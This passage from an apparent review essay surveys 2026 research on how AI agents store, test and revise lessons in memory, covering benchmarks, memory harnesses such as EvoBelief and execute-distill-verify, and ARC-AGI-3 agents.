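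In the TEPA simulations, the belief that a particular tool suits a whole class of files is also an operating assumption. But the designers had already decided what each belief was about and which results would count against it. Nobody has done this for the support agent's theory about prices, and that is much of the agent's difficulty.

Correction is hardest when one change should alter several other beliefs. In *MEME*, Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) gave memory systems rules such as "if my health condition changes to high blood pressure, switch my medication", and reported the change much later. Six systems running on GPT-4.1 mini worked out the new value of the affected fact, such as the medication, in an average of 3% of cases. When no rule gave the new value, so that the right answer was "uncertain", they were correct in an average of 1% of cases.

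The best results, 32% and 59%, came from Claude Opus 4.7 maintaining a plain text file, which cost about 70 times as much as the basic version. Opus wrote down what each fact depended on. When something changed, Opus looked for entries that mentioned it and updated them. Even when given only the relevant facts, the model that answered the questions scored 60% and 81%, so better storage would not have solved the whole problem.

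In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) store such links explicitly in memory. For each pair of related beliefs, their system checks whether the second would still hold if the first were false. They compared it with their own version of CUPMEM on 50 cases, using a score that penalises both missed and unnecessary revisions. Their system scored 7 points higher when the affected belief was one step away from the change, and 26 points higher when it was three or more steps away.

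An agent may also need to find the assumption behind several separate corrections. In an example from *Evaluating memory in production agents*, a test by the agent software company Letta, an agent's memory already held three dated corrections about office orders when a fourth complaint arrived. Claude Fable 5 replaced the three corrections with a general rule, while GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth to the list. Each correction might be accurate, but adding to the list doesn't revise the assumption behind them. Later experiments test whether agents follow the general rules they write.

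The support agent's price theory is different again, because it may never have been true, and no single remark from a customer would refute it. The closest parallel comes from *Is this machine playing?* (2026), in which agents learned to build towers by writing notes in memory files. One of the weakest builders had recorded that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. This false belief affected every tower it built. When the researchers erased all mentions of the belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. It evidently could already build them, but it had not removed the note on its own.

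## Do the lessons an agent writes down change what it does next?

The tower-building agent improved when researchers erased its false note, so a written belief can affect what an agent does. Other notes may have no effect. For example, the support agent's line about finding out why a customer is unhappy was part of its espoused theory, but not of the theory-in-use that guided its actions.

### Replacing lessons with nonsense

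In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents are faithful to their experience, meaning that changing the experience changes their behaviour. They used four memory systems, ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, the last of which is shared by a team of agents. In total they ran 13 models in nine environments, including household tasks, online shopping, mathematics and exam questions.

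They altered raw experience by deleting the text but leaving its heading, shuffling the steps, or substituting records of unrelated tasks. With condensed experience, they deleted the text, damaged parts of it, replaced it with irrelevant statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", or filled the space with meaningless symbols.

Altering the raw records usually hurt performance a lot. On ALFWorld's household tasks, G-Memory running on Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of tasks. When the researchers replaced its curated examples of successful work with irrelevant ones, it completed only 47.8%. Emptying the records that the agents had collected themselves lowered the completion rate by 6.8 points. But replacing the lessons with symbols left the rate at 77.6%, one task fewer out of 134.

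Newer models behaved much the same way. GPT-5.2's score on ALFWorld fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps in the agents' own records, while changes to its lessons had small and inconsistent effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using ExpeL to answer questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, scored 53% with its real lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones. Among six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones completed more tasks but were no more sensitive to the content of the lessons.

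ReasoningBank stores only lessons, so it can be used to check whether the agents neglected the lessons only because they also had the richer records. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate, but corrupted, irrelevant and meaningless lessons worked about as well as the real ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent benefited from having a block of text in that position, whatever the text meant.

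This pattern is discouraging for double-loop learning. An agent would naturally state a changed assumption in a lesson. If it neglects its lessons and imitates the tactics in its records of successful tasks, it could write down a better assumption and still keep its old tactics. This is an inference, because the lessons in these experiments were mostly general advice, not revised beliefs.

### Ignored, vague or redundant?

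The results show that the meaning of the lessons contributed little to success, but they don't quite show that the agents ignored the lessons. One published lesson tells the agent to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous. A capable model would probably do this anyway, so deleting the advice would change nothing even if the agent had been following it. Likewise, the support agent could follow the note "be polite to customers" and behave the same way without it.

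The alterations were also easy to spot. In the published example of a corrupted lesson, visible error codes replace some of the words, and a sensible agent would ignore them. A stronger test would replace a specific lesson with a plausible one that says the opposite, and compare the agent's actions as well as its success rate.

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. The first is the content of the lessons. They examined tasks in which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. In one, a user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. The agent remembered a lesson against opening the order details if a total was already visible, and reported $2,126.32. Without the lesson, it opened the details and correctly reported $365.42. In other cases, agents trusted a remembered page layout over the page in front of them, or stopped searching because a lesson implied that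 they already had the answer.

The agent in the refund case clearly followed its lesson. An average success rate can therefore hide lessons that help on some tasks and hurt on others. Correcting an agent that follows such lessons is a different problem from correcting one that never uses its notes.

The second proposed cause is how models process their context. The researchers estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of several Qwen3 models. The lessons had little influence throughout, the raw records had moderate influence, and the agent's most recent steps dominated in the later layers of the network. This fits the behaviour, but the measure is approximate and was applied to only one family of models. A lesson might also score low because it is redundant.

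The third cause is the task. On one set of questions that combine several facts, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with its real memory and 63% to 65% under all seven alterations. On a harder set, it scored 48% with its real memory and 43% to 47% with the altered ones. It made little difference whether the researchers altered the records or the lessons, probably because the model already knew most of what it needed. On two sets of science and engineering exam questions, GPT-4o was about equally sensitive to changes in the records and in the lessons. The difference between the effects of records and lessons is clearest when the agent has to act, as in household tasks and shopping.

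### Does memory improve later work?

An agent could neglect individual lessons and still do better with a memory than without one. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured this by running the same system twice, once with its history and once with a fresh start for every problem. Their gain measure is

gain = (average score with history − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without).

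In one of the benchmark's six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 0.205 without history and 0.551 with it when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could have improved by at most 0.795, so its gain was 0.346/0.795, or about 44%. Subtracting the score without history avoids crediting a strong model for what it could already do. Without dividing by the possible improvement, a task on which the system already did well would count for almost nothing.

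The simplest method, keeping the full history in the model's context, did surprisingly well. The table compares its average results across all six tasks with those of three alternatives. In the notepad method, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE updates a "playbook" of lessons after each problem.

| Model | Full history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
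|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested | not tested |

The figures reported by Asawa and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Sonnet with its full history had the highest gain of any system, but Mem0 matched the full history on GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than the full history on Gemini. ACE is the hardest to justify because a full run cost $63, compared with $18 for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

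Keeping the full history avoids having to choose in advance what will matter. Writing notes requires that choice, and a bad one can do more harm than having no memory. In a poker task, Sonnet scored 317 without history, 340 with its full history and only 115 with its own notes. The tasks also favoured full history because they were short, with 12 to 120 problems each. A support agent with thousands of conversations could not keep them all in context.

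Access to the full history did not fix rigid beliefs either. Asawa and colleagues rename tables and change data formats halfway through the database task. They report that systems often kept early, incorrect beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

Two transcripts from Asawa and colleagues show other ways to misuse experience. In one, from a sales task, an agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and made its next five-year forecast almost flat. When its score fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, it switched to growth of about 16% a year. It corrected each forecast for the last error without settling on a view of long-run demand. This looks like fairly pure single-loop learning, though Asawa and colleagues don't call it that.

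In the other transcript, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients in each of 20 medical studies. By the fifteenth study, its notes contained evidence about many groups that the current data didn't cover. The agent didn't apply that evidence. It dismissed 28 of the groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and submitted identical estimates for all of them.

### When the lesson never reaches the agent

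In those experiments, the model saw the lesson but it had little effect, while in others the lesson never reached the model. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave agents a stream of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The stream has 25 rules, and each comes up eight times with a new grid, often after a long gap. The agent is penalised one point for every wrong answer and every worked example it requests, and 16 if it fails. An agent that remembers a rule should be able to solve later puzzles that use it with almost no penalty.

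GLM-5.3 Flash, running in a harness called prime-agent, wrote down a rule for every type of puzzle. But the harness showed it only six stored entries at the start of each session, and selected them without information about which puzzle was coming. When a puzzle type returned, the model received the relevant rule only 40 of 154 times. After this series of puzzles, the researchers tested the agent on fresh versions of the same puzzles and compared it with a copy whose memory they wiped each time. Over three runs, memory reduced the cost by about 25%, half the reduction achieved by a simple program that replayed old examples.

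This agent's memory held a rule for each puzzle, but someone watching its behaviour might have concluded that it was ignoring the rules. To compare an agent's espoused theory with its theory-in-use, an observer therefore has to check what the harness put in the context each time.

Lenton and colleagues found a different failure in each of three harnesses running GPT-6 Luna. prime-agent carried over only the entries the model marked as global, and the model never marked any. hermes-agent loaded its stored skills every time, but they contained general advice that did not reduce the cost. openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory.

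All three models improved greatly when the researchers told them to write a program for each puzzle type, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it. GPT-6 Luna then cut the cost of familiar puzzles by 62% to 72%, and GLM cut it by 74%. The models could evidently use memory well, but people had decided what was worth storing and how to test it, much as people had decided, in writing Ye's prompt, when an agent should distrust its tools.

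Even this success came mostly from remembering solutions. On 100 unfamiliar puzzles, GLM's unguided notes saved about 8%, and none of the guided harnesses saved a measurable amount. The puzzles shared many building blocks, so an agent could have learned general principles from the first set and applied them to the second. Changing a model's weights worked much better. When the researchers trained the small Qwen3.5-9B to imitate GLM's moves, it saved 29% on unfamiliar puzzles, and about 40% when its training covered more puzzle types.

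The notes largely failed the transfer test for a revised assumption. However, most of the models were fairly small, and abstract puzzles give an agent little chance to use what it knows about the world. Notes about why telephone customers leave may transfer more easily, for example from phone calls to renewal letters.

### Unverified guesses and "dreaming"

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) compares how successive Claude models manage their own notes. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the experiments in detail. Anthropic sells both the models and the memory features, so its results call for more caution than independent research, but its transcripts show some things that success rates don't.

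In one experiment, Claude models answered the database questions from Continual Learning Bench. They saw the correct answer after each attempt and could then write a note for later sessions. Sonnet 4.6 produced scattered files of unverified guesses about its mistakes. Opus 4.7 began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to propose an explanation, test it and record the result. Most of its entries stated a rule and the evidence for it.

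Some notes had no effect because the model never opened them. Sonnet 4.6 read its memory less than half the time before answering, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. A prompt that told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses almost doubled its score. But stricter instructions could backfire with stronger models. When told to record only failures, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory, presumably because their later sessions had no confirmed facts to rely on.

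Anthropic also had Claude models play the game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had written nine files and won four badges. Sonnet recorded every battle, item and character, and its notes went out of date as the game changed. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move. Fable 5 mostly recorded plans and tested rules, and left out anything the screen already showed. Fable 5 is a far stronger model and might have won more badges whatever notes it kept, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer files cause better play.

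One false note in these games resembles the support agent's price theory. To reach the next city, the player has to cross Mount Moon from west to east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops careless players back onto the road they came from. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark but wrote down that it was east of the mountain, when it was actually west. When Claude left the building, it therefore recorded that it had crossed the mountain, and it soon fell off the ledge. It blamed the fall on walking too far west. That explanation let it keep the false belief, and it fell twice more and never reached the city in that run.

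Anthropic then ran what it calls "dreaming" on the memory folder with the false note. This is an offline review in which Claude compares its notes with transcripts of earlier sessions. Claude found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it went straight back to the mountain, crossed it and reached the city. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported in May that the company was adding dreaming to its Managed Agents service.

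This counts as double-loop learning in the broad sense used here, because many of Claude's navigation decisions depended on where it thought the building was. But it is a single case, and the correction was possible because the transcripts contained the true location. The support agent's transcripts may not contain the reason customers are leaving if the agent never asks them.

### Notes or raw records?

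Dreaming depends on the harness keeping the original transcripts, and researchers disagree about how much agents should rely on such records instead of distilled notes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against notes in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They took 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write lessons from them with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds of updating the lessons one puzzle at a time, GPT-5.4 could solve only 10 of the 19. When each update covered all the puzzles together, it still solved every one.

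The researchers picked puzzles the model had already solved, so bad luck might explain part of the drop. But they also ran the experiment ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles, and average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to the rewriting. Models merged lessons from unrelated puzzles, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, or fitted a lesson too closely to a few similar cases. The support agent could drop a condition by shortening "offer a repair visit when a fault is still open" to "offer a repair visit". A later rewrite would then start from the shorter version, with no sign that a condition was missing.

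Newer models with full control of their own memory also improved at first and then got worse. The table shows their accuracy on a longer stream of puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring the decline from the best result, picked out afterwards, exaggerates it, since some of these peaks will have been lucky. Sonnet 5 also finished above its level without memory. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, gained almost nothing from memory at its peak and ended 10 points worse off.

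On WebShop, agents succeeded 64% of the time with lessons drawn from eight examples, but only 20% of the time with lessons drawn from 128, the same as with no memory. Raw records, by contrast, remained useful as their number grew. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping records, deleting them and rewriting them as lessons, the agents mostly kept the records and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to rewrite everything.

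Agents sometimes do better with written lessons than with all their records. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and computer apps, Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks without memory, 73% with all its records and 76% with ACE's lessons. But ACE used the correct answers to write those lessons, and without the answers the score fell to 65%. GPT-5 mini scored 23% with the records and only 10% with lessons based on correct answers.

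A long-running agent can't read its whole history before every task, so it needs a way to find the relevant part. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) proposes an agent that works from summaries but keeps a complete log, which it can search for particular words. The paper cites recent studies in which plain word search over raw histories rivalled structured memory systems.

*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) makes the best case for condensing records. A raw record contains useful steps, but also details that no longer apply, so the researchers rewrote each record for the current task when the agent needed it. Agents given this short version succeeded on 62.3% of tasks, more than with the full record, and used 48.9% fewer tokens. Unlike the rewriting that Zhang and colleagues criticise, this method starts every new version from the original record, so an error in one version can't carry over to the next.

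Anthropic reports a similar benefit from combining the two. Over many dreaming sessions, Claude Opus 5 built a set of linked summary pages about 350,000 company files. On 25 questions about the files, Claude met 48% of the marking criteria with the summaries alone, 53% with search alone and 61% with both. On another task, where a single document usually contained the answer, the summaries brought no clear benefit. On a third task, the summaries grew to 1.77 times the length of the original documents. These tests concern company documents, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent learns from its own mistakes.

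Hardly anyone recommends throwing the records away, so the disagreement is narrow. *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (2026) uses its summaries only as an index, so a search returns the original conversation. The research gives good reason not to replace the records with repeatedly rewritten notes. It is less clear whether a strong model should see notes, search results or both, because these studies used different tasks and models, and none followed an agent through months of work.

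Records also help an agent with a wrong assumption because they can contradict its notes. The support agent's note "price-sensitive, discount too small" leaves out the customer's complaint that nobody returned her calls, but the transcript includes it. The transcripts also contain hundreds of discount offers that the agent could imitate, so it has to check its assumption against them, not just keep them.

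How an agent writes down a theory affects whether it can test it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that an agent can run a rule against its recorded history if the rule is written as code, but not if it is written in prose, and a mismatch shows that the rule needs revision. The support agent would find "Customers leave because of price" hard to check this way, but it could check "Customers who report a fault accept discounts as often as other customers do" by counting cases in its own log.

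## Which designs make agents test and retire their assumptions?

An agent can count cases in its own log, but only if it decides to. Several research teams have therefore built checks into the harness instead of relying on the model to check its notes, so a belief needs evidence before it can affect what the agent does. *EvoBelief* describes the most complete of these systems.

EvoBelief keeps a description of the current situation, which the harness clears after each task, and a lasting set of claims about how the environment responds to actions. Each claim has the form

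C ∧ A ⇒ Y,

meaning that if condition C holds and the agent does A, outcome Y will follow. For the support agent, C could be an unrepaired fault, A a discount offer and Y the customer staying. This resembles Argyris and Schön's theory of action without the goal, since the claim predicts what will happen whether or not anyone wants it.

### From a surprise to a rule

An invented example in the paper concerns an agent that has to make a chemical, compound X. The model expects X to be stable up to 120 °C, but it decomposes at 100 °C. EvoBelief would handle this as follows:

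1. *Predict.* Before heating X to 100 °C, the agent predicts that it will stay intact.
2. *Notice a mismatch.* X decomposes. The harness compares the prediction with the actual observation, not with the agent's summary of it.
3. *Form rival hypotheses.* The cause could be the temperature, the heating time or the vessel, so the harness keeps all three explanations.
4. *Test them.* A later task may happen to provide evidence, or the agent may run an experiment. The harness decides beforehand which results would count for and against each hypothesis, and allows an experiment only if its result could change the agent's next action.
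5. *Commit.* A hypothesis with enough support becomes a rule that can change predictions and plans.
6. *Narrow, demote or retire.* After a counterexample, the harness limits the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule loses its influence but can regain it later. The harness retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

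The commitment rule in step 5 is

Commit(H) ⇔ (N_ep ≥ τ_ep) ∧ (N_bind ≥ τ_bind) ∧ (N_test ≥ τ_test).

The three N's count the separate episodes, objects and independent tests that support hypothesis H, and the τ's are minimums that the designers set in advance. A rule that carries over between episodes needs support from at least two episodes and two different objects. If one batch of X decomposes at 90 °C, the agent can't carry that over as a rule until it sees a different batch do the same in a later episode.

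The agent never commits a hypothesis based only on the surprise that suggested it. It also doesn't count a success it achieved by following a rule as new evidence for that rule. This would help with the support agent's superstitious learning, because customers who stayed after a discount would no longer count as evidence for the theory that led the agent to offer it.

Once the agent has learned that X decomposes above about 80 °C, it can apply this to other jobs. When it analyses X, it uses liquid chromatography because gas chromatography would overheat the sample. Learning only to use a lower temperature when making X would have been a surface fix.

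### What testing achieved

The researchers compared EvoBelief with a control in which the same model chose actions and predicted their results without any influence from learned rules. They tested both systems on ALFWorld's household tasks and in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. In half the runs, the model also saw short records of earlier tasks.

| Tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5, control | Claude Haiku 4.5, EvoBelief | GPT-5.4, control | GPT-5.4, EvoBelief |
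|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 42.5% | 66.4% | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| ALFWorld with records | 57.5% | 68.7% | 55.2% | 76.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 46.7% | 64.4% | 53.3% | 71.1% |
| ScienceWorld with records | 47.8% | 68.9% | 58.9% | 72.2% |

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to cool a mug. The control tried from across the kitchen, got the reply "Nothing happens", and used all 50 of its decisions without recovering. EvoBelief had learned from tasks with bread and lettuce that it had to stand at the open fridge, and it finished in ten decisions. More than 80% of the decisions that relied on a learned rule came in a different type of task from the one where the rule had qualified. The rules therefore passed two of the five tests for a revised assumption, because they transferred to other types of task and survived the end of an episode.

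Records of past tasks provided some of the same benefit. WorldEvolver, a rival system that learns from stored events, completed 72.4% of ALFWorld tasks with GPT-5.4 when it also had those records. Its 4.5-point gap to EvoBelief could be due to chance. On ScienceWorld, in the GPT-5.4 runs without records, validated rules guided only 14 decisions, while experiments took 424 steps. Most of the direct effect there came from experiments rather than lasting beliefs.

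An experiment in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, tests whether an agent can also unlearn a rule. The agent has 24 steps to unlock a door, enter the next room and lift a box. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never opens it. The blue key works for 20 episodes, after which only the green key works, and nobody tells the agent about the change. The table shows success rates with Haiku 4.5 before and after the change.

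| Version | Control, before and after | EvoBelief, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No further complication | 48% / 50% | 83% / 78% |
| The box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0% / 0% | 62% / 95% |
| The key only unlocks the door, and the agent must then open it empty-handed | 2% / 0% | 78% / 82% |

The researchers designed the two harder versions to defeat the model's ordinary expectations, so the control's near-zero scores are unsurprising. EvoBelief probably did better after the change in these versions because it was learning the other rules during its early episodes, and those rules stayed true.

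In one run, EvoBelief first concluded that the blue key opens the door, then found within three decisions that the rule ignored whether the door was locked. It retired the rule and adopted a more precise one, which worked until episode 20 but failed in episodes 21 and 22. The harness then reopened the question. The agent was succeeding again by episode 24 and confirmed a rule about the green key in episode 26. This is double-loop learning about a belief, in the broad sense used here, and it happened without a warning that the world might change.

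When the researchers turned off the experiments, success across the two harder versions fell from 79% to 0.4%. But when they let a rule take effect after a single supporting observation, success was 68%, compared with 70% for the full system on the same set of runs. In MiniGrid the same action always has the same effect in the same circumstances, so a second observation adds little. Requiring repeated evidence is the most distinctive part of the design, but it has not yet been shown to help.

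The most difficult test was Reactor Lab, part of a set of simulated science problems called DiscoveryWorld. A reactor starts only at the right frequency, which depends on a measurable property of its crystal. The law relating the two varies from problem to problem. EvoBelief fitted several possible laws and fixed a prediction for a crystal it had not yet tried. In one problem it predicted 3,309.5 Hz, and the reactor started at 3,310 Hz. EvoBelief completed 10 of the 12 normal problems and 7 of the 12 harder ones. Three other agents completed none, although they got through about 70% of the intermediate steps.

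### What did the agent find for itself?

The agent discovered the content of its rules, such as which key worked, where to cool a mug and the numbers in each reactor's law, but its designers had decided nearly everything about how it would do so. They wrote separate code for each environment to turn events into testable claims, schedule or run experiments, and decide what counted as evidence. In Reactor Lab, their code also fitted the candidate laws. The agent's goals stayed fixed throughout.

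The language model had a small role. It proposed actions and predicted their results, but the model that chose the actions never received the validated rules. When a rule overruled its choice, the harness replaced the action without notifying the model. The agent as a whole revised a belief even though the model's expectations stayed the same.

This checking can reduce the total number of model calls. In MiniGrid, EvoBelief made about 8.5 calls per decision but averaged 98 per episode, compared with the control's 178, because the control almost always used up its steps without succeeding. The larger burden is probably the work of adapting the system to a new environment.

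### When one agent acts, judges and remembers

EvoBelief's harness uses fixed rules to decide whether evidence supports a belief. In simpler memory systems, the same model does the task, judges the result and writes the lesson. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call one consequence the *self-confirmation trap*, in which an agent makes an error, then endorses or excuses it in a lesson that will guide later work.

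In their example, an airline's rules forbid customers to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate. An agent tries anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order and saves advice to reorder them and try again. This advice preserves the false assumption that the certificate is acceptable. An accurate note that the payment had failed would not be a trap.

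The proposed remedy, execute-distill-verify (EDV), divides the work among three models. Two different models each attempt a task twice. A third compares the four attempts and proposes lessons, including when each applies. The first two models then separately review every lesson, and the harness saves only those that both approve.

The tests used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service under company rules for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Reviewers checked the shop lessons for traps without knowing which method had produced each one. The last column shows success on tasks that the agents had not used to build their memories.

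| Method | Lessons that were traps | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 76.4% |
| One agent reflects on its own attempt | 22% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank | 16% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank with four attempts per task | 11% | 81.1% |
| EDV | 5% | 85.1% |

Simple self-reflection gave almost no benefit on new tasks. EDV raised success on the telephone company's tasks from 85.5% without memory to 97.2%. The trap rates are less certain than they look, because the paper doesn't report how many lessons the reviewers checked.

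Several parts of EDV contributed to its higher success rate. On shop tasks the agents had already practised, success was 82.2% without memory and 88.6% with EDV. When one model played all the roles, success was still 86.6% to 87.1%, so separating the roles seems to help even without different models. Leaving out the final review lowered success from 88.6% to 87.1%. In a separate test, the review step rejected 88% of the wrong lessons but also 18% of the correct ones. Building the memory took 85% more tokens than self-reflection, though agents then used 21% fewer tokens per task than agents with no memory.

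EDV resembles Argyris's advice to back judgements with evidence and let others test them, but its reviewers only read the evidence and don't try out the lesson. They also carried out the task, so they may share the original misconception. The harness freezes the memory once it is complete, so EDV keeps bad lessons out but can't retire one that later becomes false.

Zhu, Qi and colleagues also tested whether bad lessons affect behaviour. They picked cases in which the agent would retrieve a known trap, and ran 60 attempts per condition. The agent repeated the error in 50% of attempts with the original lesson, 30% with the lesson removed and 20% with it corrected. Task success rates were 40%, 55% and 65%, respectively. Earlier experiments found that replacing lessons with nonsense often made little difference. These results are compatible because the lessons in those experiments were mostly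 general advice, while the traps recommended a specific wrong action.

### Checking a theory against the record

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no instructions. An agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Its score on each level depends on how many moves it takes compared with people new to the game. The ratio is squared, so an agent that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline earns a quarter of the points.

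Early results show why an agent playing such a game needs a theory it can revise. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 moves. Opus wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character, but the level was forgiving enough to clear anyway, and this success strengthened the false theory. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

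Several newer agents write their theory of the game as a program, replay their past moves through it, and compare the screens it predicts with the screens they saw. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, three agents that test their theories against recorded moves scored between 99% and 100% on the 25 public games in July 2026.

These agents do give up beliefs. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that used Claude Opus 5 to play all 25 games. It recorded 742 concepts and withdrew 143 of them, about one in five, while revising its models. This is easier in games with fixed rules. *Memento 3* (2026) treats each game as deterministic, so one contradiction eliminates a theory and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. A failed discount, by contrast, only weakens the price theory.

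*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares agents with different requirements, to find out how much the checking contributed. Under the least demanding requirements, an agent only had to keep a written theory. Under the most demanding, it had to write a program, simplify it regularly and check it against the record.

| Model and reasoning effort | Written theory | Checked program | Cost of checked program |
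|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 39.2% | 1.8 times as much |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 53.7% | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 65.6% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 74.8% | 3.3 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | 99.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | 98.8% | 3.4 times |

The checked version scored higher every time, but using a better model or more reasoning often helped more. Part of its lead came from the other requirements, writing and simplifying a program. Its lead over an agent that did both without having to check the program was between 0.6 and 8.6 points in the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 runs. The agents with a written theory could also run code, so they may have done some checking too. All these games were public before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so those models may have been trained on some of them.

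An agent's theory can fit its observations and still be of little use. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared an agent that repaired its program automatically after each failed check with one that requested repairs when it wanted them. Automatic repair produced much more accurate programs but a lower score (83.1%, compared with 88.5% for repair on request, both with Claude Opus 4.8). This difference could be due to chance, since there were only 25 games and one run of each. But a plausible explanation is that a program can predict every screen correctly without identifying the goal of the game. The version that repaired on request later reached 100% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

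Some of the benefit of these harnesses comes from better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. The same model reached 85.1% in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), where it could also store code and notes about each game.

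The strongest models may not need a harness that requires checks. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% on non-public games when the harness kept its reasoning between moves. Its best score was 62.7% when it had only the notes it chose to keep. In another setup, where it could run code, Astra wrote its own program to compare its predictions with what it saw, a kind of check that designers had to impose on earlier agents.

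### Recovering from an early mistake

In longer jobs, an agent may discover an error many steps after making it. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefWeaver, a system that addresses this problem in tasks an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer.

When something fails, a model proposes several *repair hypotheses*. Each gives a possible cause, the evidence that would support it and a check for the repair. The harness runs a diagnostic command in a temporary copy of the environment, and a model judges whether the result is consistent with the hypothesis, contradicts it or is inconclusive. The agent can focus on a repair only if the result is consistent with the hypothesis behind it.

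If the repair does not improve the result, the harness restores an earlier version of the work but keeps the evidence from the failed attempt. That evidence can also lower the priority of related hypotheses. Keeping it helps the agent avoid repeating the same mistake, which ordinary backtracking could allow.

On 113 tasks, BeliefWeaver scored 5.1 percentage points higher than the same agent did when it just continued working. This modest gain includes the benefit of saving and restoring earlier versions. The repeated diagnosis is also expensive, but Wu and colleagues cut the estimated cost of the larger model by 55% by training a small model to do much of the diagnosis.

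### Slow, noisy and hard-to-check outcomes

All these designs keep evidence separate from the conclusions agents draw from it, and require a belief or repair to pass some check before the agent relies on it. CUPMEM and TEPA treat stored facts in a similar way, and Anthropic's dreaming also goes back to the original transcripts. But nearly all the successes come from environments that give quick, clear and repeatable results, which the support agent does not get from its customers.

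Noise was already a problem in Reactor Lab. In five of the 24 problems, the relevant reading included random background radiation, and EvoBelief found no law in any of them. It completed 17 of the other 19.

EvoBelief's commitment rule would also be too weak for noisy outcomes. A discount that keeps only 20% of customers would average two successes in ten conversations. Later failures would count against the discount, so the agent might repeatedly adopt and drop it. EvoBelief acknowledges that such settings need statistical tests instead of fixed counts. With a standard test, the support agent would need about 12 customers in each group to tell a 70% success rate from a 20% one, but about 350 to tell 70% from 60%. These figures assume a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

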